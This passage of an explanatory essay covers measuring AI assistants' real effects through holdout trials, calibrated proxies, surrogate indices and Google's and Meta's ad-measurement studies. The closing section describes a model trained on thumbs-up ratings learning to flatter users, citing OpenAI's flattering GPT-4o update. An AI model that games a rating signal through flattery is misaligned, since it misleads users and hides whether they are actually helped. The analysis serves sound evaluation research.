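An employer can test for such effects by varying how many people have the assistant. It might pick half its offices at random, then give the assistant to a random 80% of staff in those offices and a random 20% in the rest. If staff without it do better in the 80% offices, they are probably benefiting from their colleagues' use. If they do worse, they may be spending more time checking colleagues' AI-written work. In the Copilot trial, the median worker had only one close colleague with a licence, so the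 results don't show what would happen if a whole department had Copilot.

### Is it fair to withhold an assistant?

Withholding an assistant is easiest to defend when not everyone could have it anyway. During the Copilot trial, Microsoft let each firm buy only 300 licences, a small fraction of what it needed to cover all its staff. A lottery was at least as fair as letting managers choose. A company that releases a feature gradually can also pick the order at random, so that the people still waiting serve as a temporary control group.

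Taking an assistant away from people who rely on it is harder to justify. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), South Korean workers who used AI heavily went without it for four days and kept a diary. The researchers expected this to be stressful, so they told participants in advance that they could leave at any time. Letting people leave makes the result less precise, but those who start using AI again can still answer the final survey, and analysts can count them in their original group.

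Some people should not be in a holdout, such as someone who talks to a chatbot during a mental health crisis or a blind person who uses an assistant to read letters. The results would not apply to them, so researchers would have to study them in other ways, for example by offering extra help to a random group of them.

Consent can conflict with good measurement. The Google experiment was convincing partly because hardly anyone noticed the missing summaries, and telling people exactly what the extension removed would have drawn their attention to it. A company could ask users to agree in advance that it may withhold some features for a limited time, without saying which or when. It should refund customers who pay for those features.

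The holdout group loses out only if the assistant helps, which is what the trial is meant to find out. When OpenAI released its flattering update to GPT-4o, a group that kept the old version would have been better off. Researchers can protect both groups by checking the results partway through and stopping if one is clearly doing worse. They should require stronger evidence at these early checks than at the end, because each extra check makes them more likely to mistake a random difference for harm.

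## Can cheap measures be calibrated against experiments?

No company can run a holdout for every combination of feature, task and user group. An assistant with 20 features, 30 kinds of task and 10 groups of users has 6,000 combinations to test. With two arms of 400 people each, the trials would need 4.8 million participants, and the company would have to repeat them whenever it changed the model. Many outcomes also appear too late for an experiment to measure. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which summarizes a workshop of 26 experts, reports that large online platforms run 10,000 or more experiments a year, but that a typical one lasts between three days and three months.

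A company could instead run some trials and calibrate a cheaper measure by learning how it relates to the effects the trials found. It could then estimate effects where it has only the cheap measure. Advertisers have tried this with attribution, even though attribution has often overstated the effects of ads.

### Predicting the results of trials nobody ran

The researchers who could not recover the results of 663 Facebook experiments without control groups have since proposed a way to borrow control groups from other campaigns. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2026), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, describe the method, whose name uses the advertisers' word for a causal effect, "incrementality". It has four steps:

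1. Run many campaigns as randomized trials and measure the effect of each, here the number of extra purchases or other actions per dollar spent.
2. Record features of each campaign that would be available without a control group. Some are known in advance, such as the target audience. Others are known only afterwards, such as how many people saw the ad, how many bought something, and how many purchases last-click attribution credited to the ad.
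3. Train a model to predict the measured effects from these features.
4. Apply the model to campaigns that had no trial.

Gordon and colleagues used 998 experiments that American advertisers ran on Meta's platforms between November 2019 and March 2020. Many of these measured several outcomes, such as page views and purchases, which gave 2,226 results in all. The researchers judged the predictions on results that the model had not seen in training, using

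R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors ÷ sum of squared differences from the average effect)

An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than guessing the average effect for every campaign, and a negative value means they are worse than that.

| Basis of the prediction | R² |
|---|---|
| Last-click count per dollar, taken at face value | 0.19 |
| Features known before the campaign | 0.35 |
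| The same, plus the average outcome in the test group | 0.46 |
| The same, plus last-click counts over seven days | 0.85 |
| All features | 0.88 |

The largest improvement came from adding the last-click count, which had done so badly by itself.

### Why a biased measure can predict well

Suppose three campaigns cause 10, 20 and 30 extra purchases, and last-click attribution credits them with 20, 40 and 60. These estimates are much worse than guessing the average effect every time. Their squared errors add up to 1,400, compared with 200 for the average, so R² is −6. But anyone who has seen the results of a few trials can halve the last-click figures and get all three effects exactly right.

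Last-click attribution overstated the average effect of the Meta campaigns by 33%, but it ranked the campaigns quite well, with a rank correlation of 0.89 with the measured effects. The error varied by industry. Last-click figures were 1.2 times the measured effect in online commerce, 1.5 times in retail and 2 times in travel, so dividing every figure by the same number would have left large errors. The model can instead learn a different correction for each kind of campaign.

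The model looks for features that vary with an ad's effect across the training campaigns, where random assignment has already measured that effect. Clicks can be such a feature even if clicking causes nothing, because they carry information about the kind of people the ad reached. By contrast, an analyst comparing individual users could not safely adjust for clicks, because people who click on an ad were often more likely to buy in the first place.

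Gordon and colleagues warn against assuming that last-click counts would predict as well for search ads. Someone who clicks on an ad while scrolling through Facebook and then buys was probably not looking for that product, but someone who types "ebay shoes" and clicks on eBay's ad was already trying to reach eBay.

### Better predictions and better decisions

An advertiser usually needs to know whether a campaign was worth repeating. Gordon and colleagues imagine a manager who calls a campaign a success if it produces more than a minimum number of extra purchases per dollar. Decisions based on the model's predictions differed from decisions based on the trial in 8% to 12% of campaigns, across a range of minimums. Decisions based on last-click attribution differed from the trial's in 12% to 20%.

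This is a much smaller improvement than the rise in R² from 0.19 to 0.88 might suggest. A manager who only needs to know whether a campaign clears a threshold can tolerate large errors for campaigns far from it. But last-click mostly erred by making failed campaigns look successful, so a manager who relied on it would keep paying for ads that didn't work.

### How far the predictions carry

The R² of 0.88 probably overstates how well a company could predict something new. Several results often came from the same experiment, so the model may have been trained on a campaign's page views before predicting its purchases. When Gordon and colleagues left out whole advertisers and predicted their results from everyone else's, R² fell to 0.72. They also left out whole kinds of campaign.

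| Campaigns to predict | R² after training on the same kind | R² after training only on other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at new customers | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Run in 2020 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Travel companies | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Small advertisers | 0.86 | 0.30 |

The result for small advertisers is based on only 55 observations. The result for 2020 is more worrying because the whole dataset covers just four months, and even in that time the relationship between the features and the effects apparently changed between the weeks before Christmas and the weeks after it.

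The method also needs many trials. R² was 0.37 with 50 results to learn from and 0.72 with 400. In *Here's a Cost-Effective Way to Tell If Your Digital Ads Are Working*, Waikar reports Zettelmeyer's advice that advertisers run experiments some of the time, but not all the time. That is realistic for a platform that can pool thousands of advertisers' campaigns, but few single advertisers could build such a model alone. Amazon already uses a version of the method. Gordon and Zettelmeyer now hold positions at Amazon, and Moakler works at Meta.

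### Correcting attribution every day

TikTok uses experiments to correct the attribution figures that its own marketing teams see each day. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Attributed, But Not Incremental*, all of whom work there, start from the share of credited new users who would have joined without the ads:

share who would have joined anyway = 1 − (extra users measured in the experiment ÷ users credited to the ads)

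If attribution credits the ads with 314 new users and an experiment shows that they brought in 100, then 68% of the credited users would have joined anyway. If that share stayed the same, the ads would have brought in about 160 of the 500 users credited to them on a later day. But the share changes, so a model re-estimates the ads' effect each day from the calendar, the state of the campaigns and signs of how many people are joining without ads.

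The researchers tested the model only on experiments run after those it was trained on, which is a harder test than a random split and closer to how the company uses the model. In the eight comparisons they report in detail, from two markets, ordinary attribution overstated the ads' effect by 179% to 334%, while the corrected estimates ranged from 7% too low to 10% too high. A machine-learning model built to identify users who would have joined anyway, but without this calibration, gave estimates from 75% too low to 58% too high.

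Across 18 rounds of experiments, the correction removed 91% of the error in ordinary attribution. TikTok's teams then changed their budgets, and the share of credited users who would have joined anyway fell by about 15 percentage points. There was no comparison group, so other causes may have contributed to the fall. Li and colleagues add that a product launch or a shift in the market can make the correction wrong until new experiments update it.

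### Short-term stand-ins for long-term outcomes

Companies face a different problem when they can run a trial but can't wait for its outcome. A surrogate is a short-term measure that stands in for a later outcome, as a quiz next week might stand in for an exam next year. Let S be the surrogate, X what researchers knew about each person beforehand, and Y the later outcome, with Z = 1 for people who have the assistant. The surrogate captures the whole effect if

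E[Y | S, X, Z = 1] = E[Y | S, X, Z = 0]

Similar students with the same quiz score should do equally well on the exam on average, whether or not they had the assistant. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) splits this condition into two requirements. The assistant must affect exam scores only through what the quiz measures, and no unrecorded factor may affect both quiz and exam scores.

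One measure rarely captures every way an assistant can affect people, so Athey and colleagues proposed combining several into a "surrogate index". Researchers use older data that include both the short-term measures and the later outcome to fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the measures. They then apply the formula to everyone in the new trial, and the difference between the two groups' average predictions is the estimated long-term effect. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) explains that the method also requires the formula to be as accurate for people in the trial as for people in the older data.

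The index can work well. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), an index based on more than one month of data gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Targeting customers based on their revenue in the first one to six months, without the index, did not detectably improve on the company's existing policy.

### How a surrogate can give the wrong sign

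Suppose a school wants to know whether an assistant will help students pass an exam, and uses completed practice problems as the surrogate.

| | Finish the problems | Pass rate of those who finish | Pass rate of those who don't | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | 50% | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| With the assistant | 80% | 60% | 50% | 58% |

The assistant raises the share of students who finish, and students who finish are more likely to pass in both groups. A formula fitted to earlier students, who had no assistant, would predict a pass rate of 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74%, a gain of 9 points. The pass rate actually falls by 7 points, because some students now finish by copying answers. The condition above fails because students who finish with the assistant pass less often than students who finish without it. More data on earlier students would not reveal this. Something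 similar happened in the high-school mathematics experiment, where ordinary ChatGPT raised practice grades and lowered exam grades.

The prediction can be wrong even if nobody copies. Perhaps hard-working students both finish the problems and pass the exam, but learn nothing from the problems. Persuading other students to finish would then have no effect, and the predicted gain of 9 points would be entirely selection bias.

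When a treatment improves a surrogate measure but worsens the outcome the measure is meant to predict, statisticians call it the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that was approved because it reduced ventricular arrhythmias, irregular heartbeats that are more common in people who die of heart problems. Later trials found that the drug increased cardiac deaths. A treatment may affect survival in ways that the surrogate doesn't measure, and *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* gives lethal toxicity as an example.

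Most of the experts at the platforms' workshop thought such reversals were rare in their own work. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix in which the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Two months is not very long, though, and the experts agreed that companies rarely publish systematic evidence on longer periods.

The known exceptions are a bad sign for assistants, because several involve the quality of content. When Facebook stopped demoting clickbait for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, people watched 0.5% less after three weeks but more after three months. An assistant that flatters its users or invents confident answers might likewise increase use at first and reduce it later. Both later outcomes were still measures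 of engagement, so a surrogate that predicted them perfectly could still fail to show whether people were better off.

### How long experiments led Google to show fewer ads

Google had a financial reason to study slow effects, because people who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore ads in general, a habit known as ads blindness. Suppose showing more ads raises revenue by 5% at first but eventually makes people 8% less likely to click. Suppose also that half of that decline happens in the first month, and half of the remainder in each later month.

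| Time since the change | Fall in clicking | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | +5.0% |
| Two weeks | 2.3% | +2.5% |
| Two months | 6% | −1.3% |
| Eventually | 8% | −3.4% |

A two-week test would favour the extra ads, even though they lose money in the end. Running the test for longer helps, but revenue also varies with the season and with other changes to the search engine, which can easily hide a slow change in people's habits.

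*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways Google separated these effects. One was to show two groups different ads for several months and then show both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had learned earlier. However, this method gave no result until the end of the experiment.

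The other method compared people who had seen the new ads for weeks with a second group, which Google picked each day from a large pool. People in the second group saw the new ads only on the day they were picked, and ordinary ads the rest of the time. Both groups were looking at the same kind of page on the same day, so the comparison showed how habits were changing.

Hohnhold and colleagues then built a model that predicted the slow effect from measures available in a short test. Their paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), identifies the main driver of this effect as the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked, including their relevance and the quality of the pages they linked to. Each data point required a study of about three months, so even Google had very few. The researchers therefore kept the model simple, and they warn that standard checks can overstate a model's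 accuracy when several of the studies tested similar changes.

Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business. They conclude that more ads do not mean more money in the long run, though short tests may suggest that they do.

### A proposal for assistants

What follows is a proposal based on the advertising work, and not a description of an existing system. A company could treat each combination of a feature, a task and a group of users as the equivalent of an ad campaign, and calibrate its cheap measures in five steps:

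1. Choose one outcome for each family of tasks, such as a later test for learning or a confirmed fix for technical support. Advertisers can compare campaigns by purchases per dollar, but an exam mark and a correct diagnosis have no common unit, so each family needs its own calibration.
2. Withhold the assistant at random in a sample of the combinations. Chance should pick the sample, because teams that pick for themselves will tend to test the features they expect to succeed.
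3. Record cheap measures among people who have the assistant, such as ratings, corrections, repeated questions and estimates of time saved.
4. Fit a simple model that predicts the measured effects, then test it on later trials and on tasks it has not seen.
5. Repeat some of the trials whenever the underlying model changes, and stop using the predictions if they miss.

Small trials would limit how well this could work. The median Meta experiment had 7.4 million people. If an assistant's true effects vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.1 (measured in standard deviations of the outcome) and each trial has 200 people per group, the standard error of each result is also 0.1. Half of the variance between results is then noise, so even a model that predicted the true effects perfectly would reach an R² of only 0.5.

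Noise can also make a useless measure look predictive. If chance puts unusually capable people in the group with the assistant, that group may give higher ratings and get better results, even if the assistant did nothing. Across many small trials, ratings would then seem to predict the assistant's effect. One remedy that Sigerson and colleagues describe is to split each trial's participants randomly in half and take the cheap measure from one half and the effect from the other.

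The workshop's experts also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, an early measurement of the outcome itself. This suggests that a company studying whether its assistant helps students could start with a short test after one week, before building a complex index from clicks and ratings. The company would still need some term-long trials to learn whether the short test predicted later results.

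### Training on the measure

Calibration assumes that the cheap measure and the real effect will keep moving together as they did in past trials. Training a model on the measure can end that relationship. Suppose that in earlier trials, each update that raised thumbs-up ratings by 1 point also raised the share of users who solved their problem by 0.5 points, because most updates had made the answers more accurate. The company then trains the next version to raise these ratings. With the same amount of training, greater accuracy would add 2 points to the ratings and flattery would add 8. Training favours whatever raises the ratings most, so the new version flatters users. The calibration predicts a 4-point rise in the share of users who solve their problem, but the real change could be zero or negative.

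The calibration was accurate for the earlier updates, and further analysis of them would not have revealed the problem. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, is probably a real example. Sigerson and colleagues give one from ordinary software. Activity after 7 days may predict activity after 60 days in past experiments, but a team that starts sending a notification every 7 days can raise 7-day activity without affecting 60-day activity.

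Combining many measures makes this harder but doesn't prevent it, because training can exploit whichever part of the formula is easiest to raise. Choosing between finished versions causes a milder form of the problem. If 20 versions are equally good and the predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the version that looks best will on average look about 1.9 points better than it is.

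A company can therefore use calibrated measures to choose which versions to test in a trial, then withhold the winner from a random group to measure its effect. It can also keep some measures out of training. If ratings rise after training but an unused measure, such as the share of support problems that come back within a week, gets worse, the old calibration probably no longer applies. This check works only if the unused measure stays out of the training data.
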